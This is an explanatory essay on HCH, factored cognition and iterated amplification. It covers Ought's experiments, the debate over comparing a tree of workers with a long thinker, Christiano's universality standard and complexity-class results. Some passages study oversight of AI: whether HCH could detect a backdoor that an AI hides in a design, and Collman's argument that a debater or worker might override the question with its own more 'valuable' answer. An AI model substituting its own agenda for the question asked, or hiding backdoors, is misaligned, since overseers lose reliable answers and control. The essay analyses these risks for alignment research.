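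Shorter messages leave less room for codes. Ought saw advantages for automation and security in keeping questions and answers to a sentence or two, but expected the best length to be at least slightly longer.

### Tasks that need new observations

The comparison between the tree and the reference is fair only if both have the same access to the world. A worker cannot work out the temperature of the water in a particular bathtub just by thinking, but this is a limit on what she can observe, so it is not evidence about whether thinking can be divided.

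This is easy to arrange for facts that change slowly. Ought suggests giving workers a function that looks things up in Wikipedia or Google, and treating it as if it always returned the same result for a given query. A conversation is harder, because each message changes the situation. If a thousand workers advising someone on where to go on holiday could all write to that person directly, they would get in each other's way.

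Ought offers two solutions. The first is a pointer to the user that nobody can copy. A worker who passes it on loses it. Sending the user a message uses up the pointer, but the reply comes with a new one. The second is to make each moment of the conversation a separate task, "Given this transcript, what should we say next?", and rerun the whole tree after every reply. This second solution fits the template unchanged, because x is the transcript.

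Christiano notes that finding out what a person values may require watching them, or letting them reflect, for longer than the day he allows. He accepts that this might be a real obstruction but doesn't think it's an important one, because an AI system with only a basic grasp of human values could still remain under human control and learn more later. Because some observations take so long, R in the hypothesis can't be someone who spends ten years running experiments while the tree has to work from what was known at the start.

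### Tasks that need a practised skill

In one of Christiano's examples, the tree is certain to fail. Suppose a person's brain contains a random rule that assigns yes or no to every possible sequence of 0s and 1s. She can take in one digit per second and then give the answer, and there is no other way to find it. Working alone, she needs about seventeen minutes for a sequence of 1,000 digits. In fifteen minutes she can take in at most 900, so a tree of fifteen-minute workers can only guess, however big it is, because the rule is random and its answers for shorter sequences give no information about longer ones.

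Pointers don't help, since someone has to take in all 1,000 digits. Returning to the same helper, as in strong HCH, helps if the helper really remembers the first 900 digits, but then one person has done the whole task, with a break partway through.

So the claim about literally all tasks can be false, depending on what people's minds are like. No real skill is known to work exactly like the random rule, and the rule doesn't refute the weaker claim about "essentially all important tasks" unless some important task works that way.

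Learning from a textbook is a more realistic case. Someone who reaches a problem halfway through a mathematics book has usually solved many easier ones and learned concepts and rules of thumb along the way. Workers with fifteen minutes can't build up this knowledge, so they need an explicit substitute. In the talk, Stuhlmüller said he wasn't sure how to provide one. He suggested starting by representing the meaning of the relevant passages as large nested structures of pointers, so that workers could ask whether one proposition implies another. In Christiano's version of the problem, people who have never learned calculus work for one day each and together write a very good textbook on general relativity. They have to explain the theory correctly even though it may be that none of them can understand it.

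*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician known for his sudden insights. The post retells the story of a puzzle he solved. On a street with houses numbered 1 to n, the numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. The task is to find n and x, given that n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan thought about it and replied with a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved all puzzles of this type.

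A tree can solve the puzzle without such a gift. The two sums are equal exactly when x² = n(n + 1)/2, so the first worker can ask 451 helpers to check one value of n each. The helper with n = 288 gets 41,616, which is 204², and the others find no square. Finding the continued fraction may be harder. The post accepts that explicit reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them, but doubts that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. A commenter thought that HCH might study an AI system with such intuitions until it understood how they worked, but that the resources needed might grow faster than any polynomial. The template allows even that growth, because any finite budget will do.

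The example also shows why the template must specify who the workers are. Ramanujan said that he knew the form of the answer the minute he heard the problem. If the workers are copies of Ramanujan, one of them is enough. If they are ordinary mathematicians and the reference is Ramanujan, the test measures a difference in talent as well as the effect of dividing the work. For a clean test of whether thinking can be split up, the workers and the reference should start with the same skills. The textbook problem is still hard under this condition, because the skill has to develop during the task.

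Workers' existing skills can make the tree's method look better than it is. An English speaker can see at a glance whether one English sentence contradicts another. Ought also considered the case of a language that none of the workers knows, where they would work out the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of all its possible pairs of phrases. It thought that designing such a decomposition would be substantially harder than the original task.

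### Which versions imply which

Under this template, a claim about all tasks implies the same claim about any smaller class of tasks. Success with fifteen-minute workers implies success with one-day workers, since the instructions can tell them to stop after fifteen minutes. Likewise, success in weak HCH implies success in strong HCH, because the instructions can forbid follow-up questions. The last two implications depend on people obeying the instructions, since they may otherwise use the extra time or communication badly.

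If the answer to Stuhlmüller's second question is yes, then so is the answer to his first, for the same tasks, provided we count one person working over time as a systematic approach. The reverse doesn't hold, as in the example of the lawyer and the law firm.

Harth's version is stronger than either on questions that have a correct answer, since no reference answer can be better than a correct one. But HCH has no size limit, and the template requires a finite budget. A finite budget is enough if every chain of questions ends, because a worker can ask only finitely many questions in fifteen minutes, and a tree with finitely many branches at each point and no endless chain is finite. If the workers behave randomly, the size of the tree varies from run to run, but we can still choose a budget that is large enough with probability 1 − ε.

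Matching a long thinker, in turn, doesn't imply Harth's version, because on a question that no person would ever get right, the tree can match the long thinker by being wrong too. Harth's version also doesn't apply to tasks without a correct answer, such as writing an inspiring essay, where Stuhlmüller's questions still make sense.

Reachability is also a strong claim. Christiano points out that arranging for many copies of a person to do a task together is easier than designing an amplification procedure that leads to the same result. If no such arrangement can do the task, no policy that can do it is reachable.

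A successful run of HCH also produces a decomposition that people can check. If each worker's reply follows from the replies she received and her own few minutes of thought, the record of the run is an argument made of small steps, each of which a person has already completed in the time allowed. If two mistakes cancel out, the run gives the right answer without producing such an argument.

Even if a checkable decomposition exists, HCH may not find it. For example, we can prove that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying together all the primes in any finite list and adding 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of its prime factors are on the list. Anyone who remembers school mathematics can check this in a few minutes, but a worker who has never seen the proof may not think of multiplying the primes. With an unlimited budget, the workers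 could try every possible set of subquestions, but they would still have to distinguish the right one from those that only look convincing.

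## The standard of comparison: a person who thinks for a very long time

The reference R is usually the long thinker, but no such person exists. Someone who spent 10,000 years on a problem would have to stay alive and sane, and remember at the end what they had learned at the start. It also isn't obvious that we should want to match their answer. People have used "the long thinker" to mean at least four different standards, and a tree could meet one and fail another.

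### Four standards

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, uses the example of a business owner who needs a contract but knows little law. Suppose the tree consists of copies of this owner, who work for fifteen minutes each and can open any law book through a pointer. We could compare the tree's contract with any of these:

- the contract the owner would write alone after studying the relevant law for a year
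- the contract of an owner who is also an expert in contract law
- the contract he would choose if he had considered everything that bears on the matter, including what he really wants from the deal
- the best contract that any systematic method could produce with as many hours of work as the tree used

So R can be one person over days or years, a domain expert, a person's enlightened judgement, or any other method with equal resources.

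A year of study doesn't always make an expert. A lawyer who has watched contracts fail in court for twenty years knows things that may not be in any book. But an owner who could study for a century might notice problems that no living lawyer has thought of.

Enlightened judgement involves aims as well as skill. The owner may begin by wanting the lowest price and decide, on reflection, that he would rather pay more for a reliable supplier. There may also be more than one enlightened judgement to match. Christiano has written that a person doesn't have very precise values until we combine the person with some process of deliberation, and that the result depends on the process. He thought he would reach somewhat different values by writing than by talking to himself, though he expected such differences to fade as he deliberated longer. If they don't fade, a tree's answer could match one version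 of the owner's enlightened judgement and contradict another.

Only the standard of equal resources counts the tree's overheads against it. If every worker spends five of their fifteen minutes reading, a third of the labour goes to reading rather than new thinking. The tree can use a million hours, so this loss hardly matters in a comparison with one person who has a year, but it matters a great deal in a comparison with a team that also gets a million hours and whose members can talk to each other all day.

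### Looking for a house

In 2021 several researchers discussed where the comparison with a long thinker had come from, in the comments on a post about training AI models that already know more than their supervisors. The post was by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Wentworth gave his contract example in that discussion. He argued that although people have had centuries to work out how an owner and a lawyer can pool what they know, an owner who is also a legal expert would still usually write a much better contract than the two working together.

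Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that an owner who could study the law for a year might do as well as the expert, and that iterated amplification offered some hope of getting this result without the year of study. A reader objected that iterated amplification adds more people rather than giving one person more time. Shah agreed that he had spoken loosely and said the hope was that perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) copies of the owner could match the expert.

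Wentworth then said he saw no reason to expect HCH to bring the same benefits as long thought, and asked why anyone did. Cotra answered with the example of choosing where to buy a house. She would be open to hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety, price and walkability. Given enough time, she would check them all in turn. If she had an army of clones instead, she could have each one check one feature of one neighbourhood. Other clones would combine these findings into an overall judgement of each neighbourhood, and others would compare the neighbourhoods in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.

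Suppose there are 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and 20 features to check in each neighbourhood. At fifteen minutes per check, the 120,000 checks would take one person 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work. Dividing the work among clones takes 120,000 of them for the checks, 6,000 for the overall judgements and 5,999 for the knockout, and no clone works for more than fifteen minutes.

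Wentworth replied that this assumes problems factor, meaning they split into pieces that people can work on separately. Cotra agreed and added that, within a larger scheme for aligning AI, the question that has to factor is how good an AI system's proposed action is.

The house problem factors easily because the list of features is given at the start. Someone who visits the neighbourhoods herself also finds out what she cares about. After the fiftieth, she may realise that she minds traffic noise far more than she thought, and go back to a quiet place she rejected in the first week. No clone sees enough neighbourhoods to realise this, and if noise wasn't on the list, nobody measured it. The clone at the top could guard against this by first asking a meta-question, such as what people most often regret about the homes they bought, but only if she thought to ask it.

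The knockout can also eliminate the best neighbourhood. If that neighbourhood wins each comparison with 95% probability, it survives thirteen rounds only about half the time. Having three clones vote on each comparison raises this to about 91% if their mistakes are independent, but copies of the same person may well make the same mistakes.

Christiano confirmed in the discussion that this was what he had in mind. If all goes well, he wrote, we can think of the tree as a human thinking for a long time, but we don't know whether all will go well. Shah didn't think the comparison had to be literally true. He thought the argument for safety needs something like the claim that a large team of non-experts can be as capable as an expert, and that the comparison mostly helps make this claim plausible. Wentworth found the claim about experts clearer, because the comparison suggests that the tree has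 the same structure as one person's long train of thought. Shah agreed that the tree doesn't have that structure.

Shah's version is also easier to test, because experts exist and other experts can compare their work with the tree's. But it fixes the standard at expert level, so an AI system that knows more than any expert might still mislead a tree that meets the standard.

### Capable, but not faithful

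Even a tree with all the ability of the long thinker might reach conclusions that the person would reject. Suppose the first worker on the contract asks for a clause that gets the owner as much money as possible if deliveries are late. The next worker writes a penalty that would bankrupt the supplier after two late deliveries. The clause is legally sound, but the owner would hate it because the supplier is an old friend. Both workers are copies of the owner and share his values, but the second couldn't apply those values because he didn't know who the supplier was.

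A single person who spent a year on the contract would be unlikely to forget about the friend. When we imagine someone thinking for a long time, we tend to assume that they still want what they wanted at the start. Christiano noted in the same discussion that this isn't guaranteed for HCH, or for a real human who lived for 10,000 years. The hypothesis as a claim about capability can therefore be true of a tree that nobody should trust, and a tree that is entirely faithful to the owner could still be unable to write a decent contract.

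### Three readings of HCH

Adam Shimi, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that the link between HCH and thinking for a long time goes back to Christiano's posts, which offer HCH as a way to specify a person's enlightened judgement. In an essay on HCH, Shimi distinguishes three interpretations of it and argues that many disputes come from judging one interpretation by the tests for another.

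Read as a philosophical abstraction, HCH is an attempt to make the vague idea of enlightened judgement precise. Nobody has observed an enlightened judgement, so there are no data to check HCH against. Shimi suggests using our intuitions about clear cases instead. For example, an enlightened judgement should draw on many perspectives and shouldn't change without new information. On this reading, HCH does well if it is simple and fits the intuitions that matter most for aligning an AI system.

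Shimi also describes HCH as an intermediary alignment scheme, between an ideal and a design that engineers could build. On this reading, we assume that HCH would give us what we want, and ask how closely a real system can approximate it and what that would require. He places Ought's experiments under this reading. They are evidence about what a tree of people can do, but not about whether people should accept its conclusions.

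The remaining reading treats HCH as a model of computation, like a Turing machine, with the human as a component whose inner workings we ignore. Researchers can then use theoretical computer science to study which problems HCH can solve. They have to assume that the human is "cooperative" or "reasonable", and Shimi thinks these words are as hard to formalise as good judgement.

He contrasts HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew all the facts, had time to consider every option, and understood themselves well enough to catch their own biases. That definition states what the result should be like but gives no procedure for getting it. HCH gives a procedure, but someone must then argue that its results have the right properties.

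If the standard is a person's enlightened judgement, and we define that judgement as whatever HCH would answer, the hypothesis is true by definition. To be worth testing, it needs an independent account of enlightened judgement, and the accounts we have, such as Yudkowsky's, describe a process that no one can run.

### Workers who answer a more important question

The hypothesis assumes that workers answer the questions they receive. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Joe Collman argues that a conscientious person might not. His argument concerns debate, where a judge has to choose the better of two answers. Suppose two systems are asked "What is 2 + 2?" One says 4. The other describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction and argues convincingly that choosing this answer would be best for the world. A judge who cares about consequences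 may well choose the second answer.

Collman thinks that sufficiently capable debaters will nearly always have something more valuable to offer than the answer to the question. They could give both, but if the length of an answer is limited, answering an arithmetic question uses bits that could instead help save the world. He was more than 99% confident that this is a problem for perfect debaters and judges who decide by consequences, and about 70% confident that he hadn't overlooked a trivial fix and that nobody could safely ignore the problem in practice.

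A commenter replied that the judge can mark 4 as the correct answer and still use the other one. Collman's post had anticipated this, noting that the judge's choice also trains the system, so choosing the more useful information encourages more of it. The judge could instead ask for the information later with a suitable question, but Collman points out that delay also has a downside. By his very rough estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about two more stars beyond our reach every second.

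Shimi applied the argument to HCH, where an altruistic worker might also answer a more important question than the one she was asked. The ideal HCH involves no training, so the part of the argument about training does not apply, but the worker can still decide that her short reply would do more good on another subject. Wentworth described how such replies might spread. A worker far down the tree ignores his task and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive, the workers above pass it on, whether or not it is true.

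Most workers have little reason to do this. Someone multiplying two numbers doesn't know what the product is for, and is unlikely to have made a great discovery in the meantime. The temptation is greatest at the top of the tree, where the reply reaches the outside world. Collman suggests that the argument may not apply to iterated amplification if developers amplify a corrigible assistant, meaning one that tries to help its user and accepts correction. This exception doesn't cover human workers, who may have causes of their own.

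The argument also shows that the hypothesis needs a definition of "at least as good". The phrase has to refer to how well a response answers the question. If it referred to how much the response benefits the world, a tree that replied to every question with the same excellent plan for preventing extinction might pass.

### When the long thinker is wrong

Wei Dai, who has long been sceptical of HCH, asked Christiano why it would be good for AI to approximate HCH when human reasoning is so unreliable. He wrote that nearly everyone is overconfident on topics including ethics, and that most professional decision theorists seem to be "two-boxers".

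The term comes from Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Two-boxers take both because their choice can't change what is in the closed box. They usually leave with $1,000, while players who take only the closed box usually leave with $1 million. Wei Dai regards two-boxing as a mistake, but many philosophers disagree. Specialists are still divided after years of thinking about the problem, so many of them must be wrong, whichever side is right.

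A blind spot counts against the long thinker as much as against the tree. If the long thinker is a convinced two-boxer, a tree that matches him perfectly will recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Adding workers who are all copies of him doesn't help much, and neither does the careful checking Christiano hoped for, because people who share a blind spot won't find the errors it hides.

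A more promising reply is Christiano's point that an AI system can learn more about human values later, as long as it stays under human control. The tree then has to avoid disasters and keep the system open to correction while people continue to debate Newcomb's problem. The reply is weaker where a mistake would affect irreversible decisions.

### Universality

Christiano later looked for a standard that doesn't involve an ideal person. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he asks whether a question-answering system A, such as HCH, is better informed than a computer program C. There may be kinds of reasoning that work but that even very large teams of people cannot understand. A program that used such reasoning could have information that A lacks.

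To find out what A believes, we ask it. C might not answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from its behaviour. For example, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves which positions it considers good. Roughly, an inference is reasonable if it doesn't do the hard work itself. Christiano says this is the least formal part of the definition.

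The next step is to define "better informed". It would be too much to ask that A be more accurate about everything, because even true information can move some estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose a die has landed on 5 and you learn only that the number is odd. The probability you give to 3 goes up from 1/6 to 1/3. Christiano asks instead whose estimates we would trust. Let 𝔼 be our own expectations, 𝔼¹ those of A and 𝔼² those of C. A dominates C if the following holds for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs:

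𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Whatever we learn about the beliefs of A and C, our estimate of X is the estimate we expect A to give. If A puts the chance that the supplier will go bankrupt at 70% and C puts it at 20%, we settle on 70%, because we think A has already taken into account anything useful that C knows.

Programs can be arbitrarily sophisticated, so no fixed A can dominate them all. Christiano therefore lets A grow with C, writing it as A[C], and calls the family "ascription universal" if A[C] dominates C for every C. Ideally A[C] is only slightly more powerful than C. One of his targets is for max-HCH with a budget of kn to dominate max-HCH with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1.

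C can be the AI system that people want to check, which makes this standard more useful than a comparison with a human expert. If C designs a computer with a hidden backdoor that would work, A[C] knows about the backdoor. A[C] also knows if the design exploits a predictable flaw in A's reasoning. C can still succeed by luck, for example by relying on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true. Domination means only that we have no reason to expect such luck.

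The difficult cases are programs that a search selected because they predict well. If the program derives its predictions from explicit premises, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying, HCH can follow the deductions, see that the premises explain the past data, and adopt them. But if the program simulates a room containing Alice and Bob atom by atom, it contains a great deal of information about them, but only as facts about atoms. HCH would have to search for a hypothesis that connects the atoms to the people. Christiano hoped that this search would not be much harder than the one that found the program, and he was more worried about programs that work for no reason anyone can give.

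He also didn't expect HCH to be universal if its workers had to handle arbitrarily complicated inputs, because such inputs could make people behave badly. He would restrict the workers to inputs they can handle sensibly. But people can use some of their knowledge only on larger inputs, and the restricted workers lose that knowledge. Someone who still has it can't regard them as universal.

The definition still depends on a person, because 𝔼 has to be somebody's expectations. A debate judged by Alice isn't universal from Christiano's point of view unless he believes that she knows everything he knows. A commenter pointed out that this includes any random number he has just thought of. Christiano regarded this as a defect and hoped for a better definition based on justified belief, but philosophers have not managed to supply a suitable notion of it. Without one, universality can't fully answer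 Wei Dai, because if the people assessing the tree are all wrong about Newcomb's problem, the tree can make the same mistake and still be universal from their point of view.

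## What a tree of workers can compute in principle

Computer scientists use "universal" in an older sense than Christiano's. A system is universal in this sense if it can carry out any computation that a program can. A tree of workers with a large enough budget meets this definition. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives more detailed results that depend on the tree's depth and what its messages can contain.

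### Workers as an interpreter

In Ought's 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller explained that workers can act as an interpreter, which is a program that reads other programs and carries them out. Take a program that adds up a list. Its definition is that sum(list) is 0 if the list is empty, and otherwise the first item plus sum(the rest). The workers need only a few rules to run it:

- For a function such as sum, ask for the value of its definition with the actual list filled in.
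- For an "if", ask whether the condition is true, then ask for the value of the part that applies.
- For an addition, ask for the value of each side and add them.

To sum the list 4, 7, 9, the workers check that it isn't empty and ask for 4 + sum(7, 9). This leads to 7 + sum(9), then to 9 + sum(), where the sum of the empty list is 0. The replies 9, 16 and 20 come back up the tree. A short list of such rules covers a whole programming language.

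Stuhlmüller concluded that if the tree can't solve a problem, it is because the workers failed to come up with the right program by combining short tasks, not because the tree can't run it. This applies even to Christiano's example of the random rule in a person's brain. A table with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows would be a program for sequences of 1,000 digits, but the workers can't find out what is in it.

Universality is a weak requirement. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would meet it, and so can a system whose workers aren't clever. *Position* (2026) reviews similar results for language models and argues that when the model and its context length are both fixed, universality comes from the surrounding system that chooses the model's next input. One of the works it covers, by Schuurmans, gives experimental evidence that a real language model can perform every single-step operation of a universal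 programming language. In Ought's system, the software that passes messages between workspaces plays the role of the surrounding system.

### Four classes of problems

In complexity theory, a "problem" is a whole family of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this number prime?" for every possible number. Researchers sort problems by how the work grows with n, the length of the question. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if it is more like 2ⁿ. Four classes matter here:

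- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in a polynomial number of steps.
- **PSPACE** contains those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win at Go on a board of any size, if the rules limit the number of turns.
- **EXP** contains those that a program can solve in an exponential number of steps. The memory can be exponential too.
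- **The decidable problems** are those that some program always answers correctly in the end, with no limit on time or memory.

Each class includes the ones before it. PSPACE is part of EXP because a program with polynomial memory has only exponentially many possible states, and it would loop forever if it repeated one, so any program that finishes must do so in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXP, and they widely believe that PSPACE lies strictly between the two.

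### What it means to access a class

In 2020 Hubinger compared proposals for training AI by the complexity classes they could access. He took the approach from *AI safety via debate* by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), which proves that debate can access PSPACE. By his definition, a proposal accesses a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy that makes every optimal model solve that problem. An optimal model is one that does as well as possible in training.

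In iterated amplification, an optimal model M satisfies M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q, where H(q, M) is the human's answer with M's help. This is the definition of HCH, so the results are about what HCH would answer. They depend on three assumptions. The human can reliably solve any problem in P but nothing harder. The model can be as powerful as necessary. The human also has "oracle access" to the model, so replies arrive at once and the time they take to produce doesn't count towards the human's own.

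Because each problem includes infinitely many questions, the strategy can't list the answers the way it could for 200 exam questions. But it can contain a program, because the human chooses the strategy after learning what the problem is. Hubinger's theorems therefore assume the step where Stuhlmüller thought a tree might fail. They imply that an optimal model's answer would be right, but not that the human could check it.

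### The proof for exponential time

Hubinger first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. In a follow-up, he proved that it accesses EXP, with help from Sam Eisenstat on part of the proof.

The proof uses Turing machines. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that is on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a fixed table lists which symbol to write, which state comes next, and whether the head stays or moves one cell left or right. Any problem in EXP has a Turing machine that solves it in exponentially many steps, so the workers can solve the problem by working out what that machine would do.

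They can't pass the tape along because it may become exponentially long, and weak HCH has no pointers. Instead, each worker deals with a single cell. Let cell(p, t) be the content of cell p after t steps, meaning its symbol and, if the head is there, the machine's state. A worker who has to find cell(p, t) asks about the same cell and its two neighbours one step earlier:

cell(p − 1, t − 1), cell(p, t − 1) and cell(p + 1, t − 1)

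The head moves at most one cell per step, so these three replies are enough. If the head was on none of the three cells, she repeats cell p's old symbol. If it was on cell p, she looks up in the table which symbol the machine wrote there and whether the head stayed. If it was on a neighbour, cell p keeps its symbol, and she looks up whether the head has just arrived and in what state. When t = 0, she asks nobody and reads the symbol from the original question, or replies "blank" if the cell lies outside it.

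All answers about time 0 are right, so all answers about time 1 are right, and so on up to the last step. Each subquestion is about a time one step earlier, so every chain of questions ends and HCH has only one solution here. To make the final answer easy to get, we can have the machine finish by returning to cell 0, writing "yes" or "no" there, and then changing nothing. The first worker asks what cell 0 holds at the end. Hubinger's version uses the same idea but counts positions from the head.

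### A machine that runs for a million steps

Suppose the machine runs for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps and the workers write times and positions in binary. A time takes at most 21 digits, and a position takes at most 21 digits and a sign, so each question contains at most 43 symbols besides the machine's table and the original input. Doubling the running time adds only one digit to each number. Short questions are enough for an exponentially long computation because m binary digits can count up to about 2ᵐ steps.

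However, each level of the tree goes back one step, so the tree has 1,048,577 levels from the last step to time 0. If every worker asks three new people, the lowest level has 3 to the power 1,048,576 workers, a number with about half a million digits.

Nearly all of these workers get a question that another worker has already answered. Only cells within k places of cell 0 can affect the result k steps later, so the level k steps back has only 2k + 1 different questions. Over all levels, this adds up to (2²⁰ + 1)², or about 1.1 trillion. If the software saves and reuses each answer, that many workers are enough to simulate a machine that takes about a million steps.

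Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove a similar result for language models. A model in their set-up can call itself on a subtask. Each call starts with a fresh context (the text the model can see) and returns only its final answer. This is close to weak HCH with a model as the worker. Their proof uses separate questions for the machine's state, the position of the head and the content of a cell. Each context must hold the input plus a number of tokens proportional to log T, where T is the machine's running time. The depth grows in proportion to T, and without saved answers the number of calls can reach about 4ᵀ. Their worker is a small, fixed neural network, so the result doesn't need a human who can solve everything in P, only one who can follow a few rules exactly.

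They also prove an upper bound, which Hubinger hadn't done. If no context is longer than L, there are only exponentially many possible questions. A single computer can list them all in a table with the answers left blank, then go through the table repeatedly, filling in each answer that follows from those already there. Each round fills in at least one blank or shows that no more can be filled, so the process ends after at most exponentially many rounds. So if an exponential-time program could do everything the workers do, weak HCH with polynomial-length messages can solve exactly the problems in EXP. This holds for trees in which every chain of questions ends, since the table method leaves circular questions blank.

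### Why depth matters

Now suppose the depth is only polynomial. The tree can still have exponentially many workers, but one computer could do all their work in polynomial memory. It would work through the subquestions one at a time, finishing each before starting the next, and erase a worker's page once she had replied. It would need to store only the pages on the path from the first worker to the current one. There are polynomially many of these, each of polynomial length, so the tree can't solve anything outside PSPACE.

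A tree of workers can solve every problem in PSPACE. If a Turing machine never uses more than, say, 200 cells, its whole tape fits in a message. A worker who has to find the tape after 2²⁰ steps first asks one helper what it looks like after 2¹⁹. She then passes that reply to a second helper and asks what the tape looks like after another 2¹⁹ steps. The helpers split their halves in the same way until each worker at the bottom works out a single step. This tree has 21 levels and about two million workers.

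Each round of amplification adds one level, so twenty rounds would produce this tree if every distillation were perfect. The cell-by-cell method would take more than a million rounds. Hubinger's result for EXP applies to a model that has already reached the end of this process, and doesn't include an estimate of how long that would take.

Depth also separates a tree from the chain of workers who pass along one draft. Yang and colleagues prove that a method that keeps all its work in a single text of limited length can solve only problems that need about that much memory or less, however often it summarises and rewrites the text. Adding a fixed number of levels of recursion doesn't help. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that small language models can reach this limit, so the length of text they need depends on the memory a problem requires, not the time. With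 a draft of polynomial length, the chain can solve the problems in PSPACE, while an unlimited tree can solve those in EXP.

The same paper cites a 2025 theorem by Williams that narrows the difference. Any computation of t steps can run in roughly √(t log t) cells of memory. Ignoring constant factors, our machine would need about 4,600 cells instead of a million. But the square root of an exponential is still exponential, so in general the tape won't fit in the draft.

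### What pointers add

Pointers let a worker refer to the whole tape instead of asking about one cell at a time. In Hubinger's proof for strong HCH, the worker gets the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and pointers to the tape on the left and the tape on the right. Each side is a list that starts with the cell nearest the head. To move the head right, the worker puts the symbol she just wrote at the front of the left-hand list and takes the first symbol from the right-hand list. She then asks one helper to continue.

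No worker reads the whole tape, so it can grow without limit. If the machine halts, the last worker sees the answer and passes it back up the chain. HCH with pointers can therefore solve every decidable problem. Simulating the machine that runs for 2²⁰ steps takes about a million workers, one per step, instead of 1.1 trillion. The proof uses pointers to text but no follow-up questions, so it works in Ought's basic workspace as well as in full strong HCH.

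Pointers avoid the limit that Yang and colleagues proved because one short pointer can stand for a text of any length, which makes the number of possible questions infinite rather than exponential. The proof requires that nobody can tamper with the text behind a pointer, and that using a pointer takes the same amount of work however many pointers there are.

| Arrangement | Messages | Depth | Problems it can solve |
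|---|---|---|---|
| One worker alone | Polynomial length | 1 | P |
| Tree of limited depth | Polynomial length | Polynomial | PSPACE |
| Weak HCH | Polynomial length | No limit | EXP |
| HCH with pointers | Polynomial length, plus pointers to texts of any length | No limit | All decidable problems |

A practical system already uses something like pointers. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps a long prompt outside the model and lets the model open parts of it and call itself on them. With GPT-5 and a single level of calls, the method handled inputs of up to about a million tokens, well beyond GPT-5's own limit of 272,000.

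### From the theorems to real trees

Shah objected that a person's limits don't look like a complexity class. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, called clauses. No one knows a polynomial-time method for it, but Shah can solve any SAT puzzle with fewer than ten clauses. Multiplying numbers is in P, but he can't multiply a trillion of them together. A complexity class describes how work grows as questions get longer, while a person has a fixed amount of time and attention.

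A problem can also belong to a complexity class without anyone knowing how to solve it. Another commenter imagined asking an AI system to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine design when people have no good method. The system invents one and runs it in a reasonable time. The problem was in P all along, but nobody had written the program. Much of what people want from advanced AI may be like this, and a proof that HCH can reach EXP doesn't help with such tasks.

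The proofs also assume that workers make no mistakes. If each worker in the million-step chain with pointers makes a mistake once in a million questions, the chance that nobody makes one is only about 35%. Real workers would need to check each other's work, which the proofs don't include.

Yang and colleagues tested how well models can follow a recursive procedure in practice. They trained a fairly small model on SAT puzzles written as stories. The model tried a value for one variable, called itself on the simplified puzzle, and tried the other value if that failed. It got 98% of the easy puzzles right and 95% of the medium ones. On hard puzzles, which had more clauses than any in its training, it got 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

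In a second experiment, they trained an even smaller model to reproduce the search of an exact solver for Go on a 4 × 4 board. With separate contexts, it predicted the whole search correctly for 91.8% of new positions, compared with 73.4% for the same network working in one long text. On searches longer than those in training, it得 38.5% with separate contexts and 1.0% with one text. The longest context it needed on ordinary positions was 54 tokens, while the single text ran to as many as 16,356. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) supports part of this pattern in theory, predicting that separate contexts should help on problems unlike the training examples but add little on similar ones. In the Go experiment, they helped noticeably on both.

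The results of Yang and colleagues' two experiments are evidence that a model can run a recursive program with very little text in view, and that it becomes less reliable as the problems get larger. In both experiments, the training examples showed the model how to split each problem, so the results don't tell us whether it could have come up with the program itself.

### Arguments about optimal models

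One commenter on Hubinger's post thought the theorems undermine the case for safety. Optimal models would solve problems outside P, he argued, and we can't build machines that do that, so we can't build optimal models. If the safety arguments for these proposals apply only to optimal models, they don't show that any model we could build is safe.

Others disputed the first step, because ordinary computers can solve small cases of problems outside P and only the large cases take too long. Shah added that if people can solve everything in P, as the theorems assume, and machines can solve nothing outside P, then no machine could solve a problem that people can't. He thought at least one of these premises had to be wrong.

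Hubinger accepted the main point, that arguments about optimal models don't necessarily carry over to real ones, but he didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the proposals. In his view, it means researchers need guarantees that also hold when a model falls short of the optimum.

The objection is still serious for iterated amplification. Some problems in EXP provably have no polynomial-time program, so a distilled model that always answers quickly must get some of their questions wrong. The theorems don't show which questions those are or how much harm the errors would do. Irving and colleagues had called their own complexity results "analogies only" and written that no practical system can achieve optimal play. Shah still valued the results. He compared them to a proof that a learning algorithm works under ideal conditions. Such a proof gave him more confidence in the algorithm,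 even though real conditions are never ideal. He found the proofs for amplification less convincing than the one for debate, because they have people simulate Turing machines and he didn't expect real systems to work that way.

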